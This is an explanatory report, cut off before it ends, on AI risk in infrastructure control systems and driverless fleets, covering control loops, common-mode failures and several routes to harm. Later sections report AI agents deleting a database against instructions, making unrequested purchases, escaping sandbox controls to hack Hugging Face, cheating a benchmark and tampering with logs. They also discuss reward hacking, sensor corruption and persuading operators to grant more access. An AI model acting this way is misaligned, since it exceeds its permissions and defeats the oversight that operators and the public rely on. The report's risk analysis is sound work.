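# Computer-controlled infrastructure and driverless fleets, and how much harm a misbehaving AI could do through them

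## What does it mean for infrastructure to be under computer control?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly endangers a society, such as power, water, transport, payments and health care. Much of it runs through control systems, which are computers that read sensors and move physical equipment such as breakers, valves, pumps and brakes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports in its *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023) that such systems exist in all sixteen sectors the US government treats as critical. Digital controls spread because they became cheaper and better than mechanical ones, and the switch also connected machines that had previously been isolated.

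A driverless car is also a control system. Its sensors include cameras, and it controls brakes and steering much as a waterworks controls valves. A company that runs thousands of these cars can send new software to all of them from one place, much as a grid operator can send commands to thousands of breakers from one control room. Some of the software in these systems is now AI. How much harm a misbehaving AI could do through them depends as much on how the equipment accepts commands as on the AI itself.

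### From a sensor to a valve

As a simple example with invented numbers, a utility wants to keep the water in a town's hilltop tank 5 metres deep. A sensor sends the water level to a controller, a small computer beside the tank, which subtracts it from the target, or set point. If the level is 4.6 metres, the shortfall is 0.4 metres, and the controller opens the inlet valve in proportion. As the water rises, the shortfall shrinks and the valve closes. According to NIST, each cycle of such a control loop can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. Computers run these loops partly because people cannot keep up with the faster ones.

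The operator works elsewhere, often many kilometres away. A server in the control centre polls the tank at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and shows the level on a screen. Suppose the operator expects a hot weekend and raises the set point to 5.5 metres. She sends only this number to the cabinet, by radio or cable. On its next loop, the controller finds a larger shortfall and opens the valve further. Pipelines, railways and power lines work in much the same way.

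That loop works the same way whether a person or a program chose the set point. Control loops can also be nested, with one calculating the set point for another. Software that picks set points therefore controls the valve without being directly connected to it.

Now suppose the level sensor sticks at 4.6 metres. The controller keeps computing the same shortfall and holding the valve open, and the tank overflows even though every part except the sensor is working correctly. An independent safety layer is meant to prevent this. It is a separate device that forces a safe state whatever the main controller commands. At the tank it might be a float switch, with its own wiring, that shuts the inlet at 6 metres. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants have a more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Designers used to keep these systems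 physically apart from the main controls. According to NIST, some newer ones exchange data with the main controls, or even come in the same box from the same vendor. They must still meet the same safety standard, but their independence now has to be checked.

On a power grid, the equivalent of the valve is a circuit breaker, and the nearest thing to the float switch is a protective relay, a device that can open the breaker on its own programming without waiting for the control centre. Relays protect equipment very well, but they mostly measure conditions on their own line. An order to open a healthy breaker may not push those measurements past any threshold, however bad the order is for the region.

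If the computers fail or nobody can trust them, the last resort is manual fallback, which means running the system by hand and requires staff who remember how to do it.

### Fixed logic, learned models and agents

People use "AI" for very different software in these systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), official guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, counts even plain if-then control routines as a form of AI. It is better to distinguish three things when judging danger.

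Fixed control logic follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as "close the valve if the level passes 5.5 metres". The same input always gives the same output. It goes wrong when the rule or the reading is wrong, or when no rule covers the situation. A short rule is easy to inspect afterwards, but a large program is harder to check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) that only digital control systems with relatively simple designs can be fully tested.

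A machine-learning component learns a pattern from past data and uses it to forecast or recommend. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an example. A transmission line can safely carry less power in hot, still weather and more when it is cool or windy. Operators have traditionally used one cautious limit all year, but they can use a model fed with local weather data to decide when to raise or lower it. If the model overestimates a line's capacity on a windless afternoon, a dispatcher who relies on it may overload the line, even though the model itself operates no equipment.

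CISA lists several ways this happens. Models drift, or lose accuracy, as the plant or its surroundings come to differ from the training data. False alarms distract operators and cause needless shutdowns. Because engineers often cannot tell why a model gave an output, they take longer to find the fault and recover. Staff who rely on a model for years lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

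An AI agent takes a goal, chooses steps, and carries them out with the tools it has. Often a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) chooses the steps. The agent's permissions are the actions its owners have authorised it to take with the tools and equipment it can reach. If a chatbot gives a false pressure reading, an operator may notice, but an agent that makes the same error may already have changed a set point. CISA judges that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. It also advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. According to CISA, language models and agents typically run on the business network, while the models closer to the equipment are mostly predictive. CSIS likewise finds that grid operators prefer to keep AI in an advisory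 role.

One product can contain more than one of these. A driverless car may use a learned model to recognise a pedestrian and fixed logic to apply the brakes, so it can be hard to tell whether the AI caused a crash.

### Malfunction, misalignment and misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the ways AI causes harm by who, if anyone, is the adversary.

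A malfunction involves no intent to cause harm. In their example, which they classify under "mistakes", an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing an outage.

The adversary in misuse is a person who deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as a hacker who gets its help to attack critical infrastructure.

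A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent that schedules repairs for an electricity company might be trained to reduce the outage minutes in the company's records. It could learn to do this by logging faults as planned maintenance, so the figures would look excellent while the network decayed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this goal misspecification, because the target did not properly capture what people wanted. They also describe cases where the target is sound but the system learns the wrong lesson from training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

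Malfunction and misalignment can be hard to tell apart. If the grid agent had the maintenance record and overloaded the line anyway, because training had rewarded it for delivering power, Shah and colleagues would call that misalignment, though the line burns out either way. (Bengio and colleagues use "malfunction" more broadly, to include misalignment.) Ordinary testing catches many malfunctions but is a weaker guard against misalignment because, as Bengio and colleagues report, AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Misuse also differs from a random fault because a person can time it for the worst hour.

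### What decides the size of the harm

Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the systems it touches are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Besides these features of the AI's position, four properties of the equipment determine the scale of the damage, whatever kind of misbehaviour causes it.

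- How many units respond to one command. One operator's set point moves one valve. One over-the-air update, meaning new software that a company sends by network, can change every car it owns.
- How alike the units' failures are. Do they fail one at a time for their own reasons, or together for a shared one?
- How much physical energy they hold. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 190 kilojoules, and at 100 km/h four times as much. A parked car carries none, so it can block a road but not run anyone over.
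- How long recovery takes. An operator can reclose an undamaged breaker quickly, but a burnt-out line needs a crew and parts. NIST treats speed of recovery as a major mark of a good security programme.

The harm from one event is roughly n × (e + c × T), where n is the number of units that fail together, e is the immediate damage each unit does with the energy it holds, c is the loss for each hour a unit is out of service, and T is how many hours it stays out. The first two properties determine n. The formula underestimates the harm from large events because it gives the thousandth failure the same weight as the first.

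The thousandth failure can be worse than the first partly because failures can cascade, with one overloading or disabling other parts, which then fail in turn. In an example from NIST, a fault in the radio network linking a control centre to its equipment cuts off monitoring and control. As a result, a large generator goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance causes a wide blackout, which can then affect refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

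In a common-mode failure, which the nuclear industry calls "common-cause", many units fail together because they share the same software, supplier or signal. One unit's failure doesn't need to cause the next. A common-mode failure can also start a cascade, when a shared fault disables many units at once and the remaining units cannot carry the load.

The NRC also classifies common-cause failures by whether the equipment fails to do something it should or does something it was not told to do. In a fleet of cars, the first type means that cars stop in the road, and the second means that they drive when they should not. The damage from each type depends on different terms in the formula.

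### One faulty car and one faulty update

Imagine a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars in which each car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day.

Suppose first that each failure is caused by something particular to that car, such as a worn connector. Then the fleet has one failure a day on average. Some days there are none, and some days there are two or three. The chance of ten or more in one day is about one in nine million, so the company needs only a couple of tow trucks.

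Now suppose every failure is caused by a faulty update that goes to all the cars. Each car still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and the fleet still averages one failure a day. But on 999 days out of 1,000 nothing happens, and on the remaining day, which comes once in a little under three years, all 1,000 cars fail. A safety report that gave only failures per car per day would show the two fleets as identical.

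Real fleets lie between these extremes. Engineers often describe the mixture with a beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software. If only a tenth of the failures in the imaginary fleet are shared, all 1,000 cars still fail together about once in 27 years, whereas in the fleet with worn connectors this would never happen in the life of the universe.

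This is why the similarity of failures matters most when control is centralised. Central control is designed to let one command reach many units, because that is where the savings come from. The danger then depends on whether those units fail together. Failing together also affects the other terms, including recovery time. Two tow trucks can clear one stranded car within the hour, but if a thousand cars are stranded, most of them have to wait in a queue. Centralisation can also help with recovery, because the channel that carried the bad update can carry the repair, provided that the channel and the cars' computers still work.

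Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, point out that a spare mechanical part gives protection because it wears out at its own pace, while a second copy of the same program, given the same inputs, gives none. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup navigation unit, but it had already shut down for the same reason when the main one failed. NATS, the British air traffic service, kept a standby server ready, but it ran the same software as the primary. Both went down, and the outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

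Cars on different streets get different inputs, so a flaw triggered only by an unusual scene should affect them one at a time. But the same update, map or clock signal reaches all of them. Buying software from several suppliers helps less than one would hope. In an experiment that Ashmore and colleagues describe, 27 students each wrote a program to the same specification, and the programs shared more faults than would be expected by chance.

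A long record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In June 2020, all three primary flight computers on an Airbus A330 arriving from Shanghai failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The pilots braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without the problem appearing. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to keep AI mistakes a smaller danger than misuse or misalignment. They may well be right about harm to humanity as a whole, which is the scale they consider, but the aviation record is less reassuring about the loss of a city's fleet or a country's air traffic system.

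All of this concerns accidents, in which cars behave alike because they share a flaw. Under misuse or misalignment, cars can behave alike without a shared flaw, because a person or an AI with permission to command a whole fleet can send every car the same order, and cars that are working properly will follow it.

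## How much of the power supply, transport and trade now depends on software and AI?

In rich countries, power, transport and trade depend almost completely on software but only partly on AI. Most programs that control equipment follow fixed logic. AI mostly supplies forecasts and recommendations that those programs and their operators use. AI's share is growing, but nobody has measured it well.

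How much authority an AI has matters more here than how many companies have bought it. AI advises when a person reads its output and decides what to do. It acts under approval when it prepares an order that a person must confirm. It acts alone when its order reaches the equipment without a person's confirmation, even if somebody is watching and could step in.

### Forecasting and dispatch on the power grid

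Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment, so grid operators start from a forecast of demand. Learned models forecast demand well because it depends in complicated ways on weather, holidays and habits. The AI's role is formally advisory, but its forecast also feeds the dispatch program, which decides how much each power station should produce. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, runs such a program about every five minutes. It takes the generators' price offers, the expected demand and the limits of the lines, works out the cheapest safe combination, and sends each plant a target. The program follows fixed rules, and operators can override its targets but do not approve each one.

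If a machine-learning model forecasts demand of 60,000 megawatts for tomorrow afternoon and customers use 63,000, too few plants will be running and the operator will have to call on reserves. If the reserves are large enough, the error costs only money.

In International Energy Agency (IEA) surveys cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their equipment and 54% to develop the network, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as support for operators, giving them recommendations so they can decide faster. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) reports that when six system operators from Europe, Australia and the US compared their work in September 2024, most were still exploring the technology. Britain's national control room already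 receives solar forecasts from a machine-learning model built by the non-profit Open Climate Fix.

Announced plans go well beyond this. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy named 278 research projects under its Genesis Mission. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* highlights several aimed at grid operation, including an award to the Electric Power Research Institute for agent software on local distribution networks. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing Amazon's AI tools as aids for grid operators, but in its own research control centre. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has a forecasting partnership with Google, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections, according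 to Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*. Engineers have months to find a potentially expensive mistake in a connection study, while an operator who gets bad advice during a storm may have only minutes to catch it.

### Outages, home equipment and data centres

When a tree brings down a local line, software that follows fixed rules restores part of the supply on many networks. Sensors locate the fault, and the software opens the switches on either side of it, then closes another to supply the customers beyond it from a neighbouring line. Some utilities let the software act alone, while others have a dispatcher approve its plan. AI is mostly used earlier, in an advisory role. CSIS describes weather models that predict where a storm will do damage, so that utilities can trim trees and send out crews beforehand. Some operators have also started using AI to isolate faults, according to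 RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*.

Software often controls equipment on customers' premises with no person involved. Solar inverters, for example, convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid, and their manufacturers usually keep an internet connection to them for monitoring and updates. In a 2025 study for the trade body SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled well over 3 gigawatts of installed inverters. In full sun, 3 gigawatts of inverters can supply about as much power as three large nuclear reactors. A harmful command could reach the inverters through these connections whether or not AI was involved.

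Software already runs large batteries on its own. Tesla's Autobidder, for instance, forecasts prices, bids in the electricity market, and charges or discharges the battery accordingly. In a virtual power plant, software runs thousands of home batteries, electric cars and thermostats as if they were one power station. According to CSIS, the US Department of Energy expects such plants to meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030. People can set the overall target, but they can't approve the order sent to each thermostat. The benefits may be large. When RAND researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe, AI that trimmed heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%.

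Data centres affect the grid as customers. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, and the IEA expects them to use 950 by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Their demand grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Their own software controls when they disconnect from the grid. In July 2024, a faulty transmission line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip several times, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power at almost the same time. The grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand within moments, according to NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America. This happened because many sites had similar protection rules, and no AI was involved.

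### Gaps in the evidence on utilities

Industry surveys suggest more autonomy than the IEA's figures do. S&P Global found that energy companies had invested faster than other industries in autonomous agents and put more emphasis on uses with little or no human intervention. The National (2025) reported that about 20% of energy companies were using AI agents, citing a study by Microsoft and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Microsoft sells such systems, so the figure warrants some caution. Both surveys also cover energy companies broadly and count an agent that processes invoices the same as one that could open a breaker, which is probably why they seem to conflict with the caution of grid operators. CISA's observation that agents usually run on the business network supports this explanation.

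Public records do not yet show how much the power supply depends on AI. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year. Officials called this one of the first such efforts in the US, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), which lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the current uses. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said a month later that his office knew the state's utilities used AI but that the extent was not public. He wants details of each system and its human oversight. His petition cites statements by two utility companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI tools, according to Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator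 To Probe AI Use* (2026).

An inventory will help only as far as utilities know what their systems do. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. If that is right, a utility might not recognise that AI had caused a fault, even after a blackout.

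### Ports, warehouses, railways and air traffic

The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that all ten of the largest US container ports use some automation, often cameras at the gate that read container numbers. At the most automated terminals, such as those on Rotterdam's Maasvlakte, a central program chooses which container to move and where, and driverless vehicles and stacking cranes carry out its orders without a person approving each one. Most of this software follows fixed rules. If the program stops, the terminal stops too, because only the program keeps track of where everything is.

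Warehouses have gone further with AI. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, and that a new AI model would route the robots and cut their travel time by about 10%. That model directs a very large number of robots on its own. But the robots are slow and mostly work in areas closed to people, so a shared fault would mainly delay parcels.

Lorry drivers have long used route-planning software, but they can depart from its routes. AI agents now handle some freight paperwork on their own. C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, said in 2025 that its agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including quoting prices and processing orders. A bad quote doesn't misdirect freight by itself, but thousands of wrong bookings could send a lot of it to the wrong place.

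Railways mostly use automation as a safety backup. Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. US railroads finished installing it in 2020 on the roughly 57,500 miles of route where it is required. In Western Australia, though, the mining company Rio Tinto runs ore trains with no driver on board and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Both systems can act without human input, but they mainly follow fixed rules.

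Air traffic control software remains mostly advisory. It tracks aircraft and warns of possible conflicts, and a human controller gives the instructions. But controllers still depend heavily on it. Ashmore and colleagues analysed a 2023 outage in the flight-plan system run by NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. Staff could enter flight plans by hand, but at only a fraction of the normal rate, so NATS had to restrict traffic even though the radar and radios worked. The difference between what computers handle and what people can manage without them is a better measure of dependence than the number of AI products in use.

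### Why operators automate

Some decisions on a power grid, such as those in its control loops, are too fast for people, and others involve too many possibilities. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER Magazine, says the US grid has about 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire. He says the plausible combinations of weather, demand and generation can run into the billions, but operators analyse only a few. He claims his AI models can finish connection studies in minutes instead of the months or years they take now. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, also says that too much data and unfamiliar operating conditions strain control-room staff.

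Saving money is another reason to use AI on the grid. CSIS says congestion on transmission lines costs the US more than $20 billion a year, because operators have to run expensive plants when cheap power cannot get through. IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines and save up to $110 billion a year in power plant operating costs by 2035. Both estimates assume that companies overcome many of the current barriers to adopting AI.

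Staff shortages make automation attractive but also slow it down, since utilities lose data scientists to technology firms that pay far more, as the World Economic Forum notes. A senior US energy official said that some small municipal utilities have just one person working on IT (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). A utility like that will probably buy its AI from a supplier that serves many others and is unlikely to test it closely, which makes it more likely that a single fault will affect many utilities at once (a common-mode failure).

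### How manual skill fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial control rooms. An operator who only watches an automatic system gets little practice at running it, but her remaining job is to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

The best evidence on how automation affects operators' skills comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed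 instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse. If grid operators are similar, after years of relying on software they would still know how to open a breaker by hand but might be slow to work out which one to open.

Accidents are harder to interpret. In 2009 an Air France Airbus lost its speed readings over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew let the aircraft stall, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill, rather than lost it by relying on automation.

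The clearest evidence that using AI itself weakens people's skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But it compared only the three months before and after AI was introduced, and a utility may rely on a forecasting model for a decade, so its staff's skills could decline further. Grid control rooms seem to have no comparable before-and-after measurement, and their simulator drills may slow the decline.

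### RAND's model of AI spreading through a grid

A tool that is safe at one company may cause trouble when many companies have it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explored this with a game-theoretic model of a grid. Some players run generators and choose how much power to produce. The others, called aggregators, choose how much demand to take on for their customers. The model scores the whole system by its social welfare:

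welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |demand + line losses − generation|

The last term is a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand, and λ is large enough that no player can ignore it.

At each step, one randomly chosen player reconsiders its choice, unless a communications failure has cut that player off. The player usually picks the option with the best payoff but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of choosing option a is exp(T × u(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all options, where u(a) is the player's payoff from option a and T is how strongly the player favours the best option. With two options worth 1 and 0, a player with T = 2 picks the better one about 88% of the time.

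Tapia and colleagues represented AI as one of four advantages given to some players: more frequent decisions, fewer communications failures, a higher T, or a wider choice of options. With the wider choice, AI players could consider every possible output or load, while the others could consider only options close to their current one. The researchers raised the number of AI players in stages from one of each type to twelve, and ran each case 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

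Only the wider choice of options caused trouble. With a few AI players, welfare rose towards its maximum, near zero in the model's units. With more, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much worse stable state. This was apparently the state at about −4.5 million that the researchers had found when they first rebuilt the model. In those earlier runs, none that settled there recovered. Occasional bad choices caused the falls. A player with few options can make only a small mistake, which the next player can offset, but a player with every option open can make one too large for the next to correct. When the researchers limited the AI players to nearby options too, welfare settled at about −970,000. This avoided the collapse but fell well short of the best cases, which ended near −15,000.

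The result is suggestive at most. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a fall in welfare in the model does not represent a blackout. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, which did not show the higher of the two states. The paper also leaves unclear how many AI players are too many, because it gives the well-behaved case as three of each type in one passage and six in another.

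A deeper problem is what counts as AI. Every player in the earlier model could already consider every option, so Tapia and colleagues' "AI" players are its ordinary players, and the cautious human is the new element. The finding could equally be that cautious players steady this particular game. RAND's own popular account suggests that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI's moves, but the model doesn't represent understanding or confusion. The practical advice to limit how far an automated system can move equipment in one step still seems sensible, especially if many operators use similar systems.

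### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster said that the next great failure might come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In Gartner's example, a predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off customers across a region or country. Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, tests on a simulated copy of the system, and a way to reverse changes quickly.

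Gartner published this in a press release that gave no probability or method, did not define a national shutdown, and referred clients to a separate report. CybersecAsia made much the same criticism and added that security vendors can easily amplify such predictions in their marketing. It also argued that poorly managed accounts and permissions around the AI are the larger danger. One of the executives it quotes for this view also has a commercial interest, because he heads Keeper Security, which sells software for managing accounts and permissions.

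The mechanism is plausible, since bad configuration has caused plenty of ordinary software failures, but the forecast is harder to accept. Gartner says that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but the IEA's surveys found that fewer than a quarter of grid operators used AI in daily operations, and mostly for advice. For the example to come true, an operator would have to let a learned model cut off customers across a region, or staff would have to follow its advice without checking it. A flawed update script could also shut down a network with no AI in it, and Gartner does not say whether that would count as fulfilling the forecast.

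## How could a misbehaving AI come to affect physical systems?

Gartner's example covers two ways a misbehaving AI could affect physical equipment: using authority it already has, and misleading the people in charge. An AI could also break into the controls, or many AI systems could go wrong at the same time. These four routes have different requirements, which are easiest to compare using one invented accident in which healthy breakers open at twenty substations on a hot afternoon and half a million people lose power.

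### An AI that already has control

The shortest route is for a grid operator to let an AI agent decide when to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. The agent might then mistake ordinary demand for a shortage and open the breakers. Even an agent that wasn't clever and had no bad aims could do this if it had a connection to the breakers, permission to use it, and no safeguard in between to block the command. Protective relays may well let the command through.

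AI systems have already misused their access on a small scale in ordinary software. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before doing anything irreversible. Both systems already had the access they misused, and the only safeguard was an instruction or a trained habit. A utility that wants an agent to read breaker positions but never move a breaker would do better to give it a connection that cannot carry commands than to rely on instructions or training.

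A low error rate is not enough to make such an agent safe. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales points out in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause more accidental harm, if it runs interconnected systems in which one failure brings down everything. Suppose human dispatchers make ten switching errors a year, and each one cuts power to 1,000 people. An AI replaces them and makes one error every five years, but that error cuts power to 500,000. The AI makes errors fifty times less often, yet the average number of people who lose power each year rises from 10,000 to 100,000.

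### An AI that breaks in

An AI without authority over the breakers would need the skill to get into the utility's systems, a path from there to the control network, enough knowledge of the equipment to have an effect, and some reason to do it.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside judged that cyberattacks that physically damage infrastructure take so much skill and effort that perhaps only nation-states could carry them out. Their example is a Russian military unit's 2015 hack of Ukraine's power grid, which left more than 200,000 people without power, though only for several hours. Keeping the power off across a large area for longer is harder still. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected AI to make attacks faster, stealthier and more numerous, but they thought it might also help defenders and that it was unclear which side would gain more.

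A person who misuses an AI supplies the reason for the attack. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains how an AI could have its own reason, even though nobody wanted harm. An AI that pursues a goal sets itself subgoals, and more control over its surroundings helps with almost any goal. In one of his examples, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer systems comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles.

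Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, and he argues that people could build one once they know how to build AI smarter than themselves. He accepts that researchers may learn to align such systems well enough to prevent harm, but he replies that they have not learned this yet, and that a slight misalignment matters more as the gap in power between the AI and people grows. His argument supports caution, but it concerns what could happen and gives little idea of how often an AI working for a utility would try to leave the systems assigned to it.

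### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems they had not been given access to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. The agents also got into other outside environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

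The agents seem to have been trying to score well on a test called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated at OpenAI's request. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously working out what it could do.

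That is only partly reassuring. It suggests that the agents were not trying to do damage, but also that an agent can break into a company for reasons that have nothing to do with the company. An agent could target a utility if it held data or computing power useful for some unrelated task.

As far as anyone knows, the intrusion damaged no physical infrastructure. To operate a substation, an intruder who had broken into a utility's servers would usually still have to cross from the business network to the control network, work out what the equipment does, and get past any independent safety layer. The agents were also taking a cybersecurity test, so hacking was already part of their job. An agent that schedules repairs would have to depart further from its task to attack anything.

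People had time to notice the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. It appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This matters to any utility that relies on its supplier to spot a misbehaving agent, because few organisations are better placed than OpenAI to watch its own models.

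The outside investigators could not determine how the behaviour arose. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR has since said that a full inquiry would have to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The second question matters more for infrastructure. If the agents stopped at servers only because servers were all they needed, their restraint would be weak evidence of what similar agents would do at a power company.

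### An AI that misleads the people in charge

In the third version of the accident, an AI convinces a dispatcher that the grid is about to fail, and she opens the breakers herself. The AI can cause this without permission to operate anything, as long as she trusts it and can't check its claim in the few minutes she has.

An AI can affect physical systems simply by malfunctioning, for example by overestimating how much power a line can carry. But training can also push an AI towards misleading people. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly but badly for the things they actually care about. For example, training a system to reduce reported crimes is easier than training it to prevent crime, and the system could reduce reports by suppressing complaints. He expects people to notice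 such problems and correct the measures for a while, until the systems become too complicated for them to follow.

A control room is especially vulnerable to false sensor readings, because operators know the state of the grid almost entirely through screens. In the LessWrong discussion of *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman quoted Christiano's earlier argument that an AI can often make sensors show good results more easily than it can achieve them. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting sensors would leave hints at an intermediate stage, which even a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late. If he is right, a utility gains a lot from checks that its main AI cannot alter, such as a separate meter or a phone call to someone at the substation.

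Persuasion can also make the other routes available to an AI. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. This might not look like manipulation. For example, an honest agent or a misaligned one might report, after every storm, how many minutes customers lost while it waited for a dispatcher's approval. The figures could be correct, and the utility could reasonably decide to drop the approval step.

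People may also understand less of what they are approving. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano notes that AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person and may think much faster. Someone who installs an AI system today usually has to understand the job quite well, but Christiano expects AI to take over some of that work too. Manual skills have faded in cockpits and clinics, which suggests that staff who supervise such systems for years would find it harder to object.

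It is hard to say how large this danger is now. Bales, reviewing research up to early 2025, found that text from language models was roughly as persuasive as text written by people, but those studies mostly concern opinions and disinformation. Trained dispatchers with instruments and written procedures are probably harder to mislead than members of the public, though they also have more reason to trust a system that has been right every day for a year.

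### Many systems built on one model

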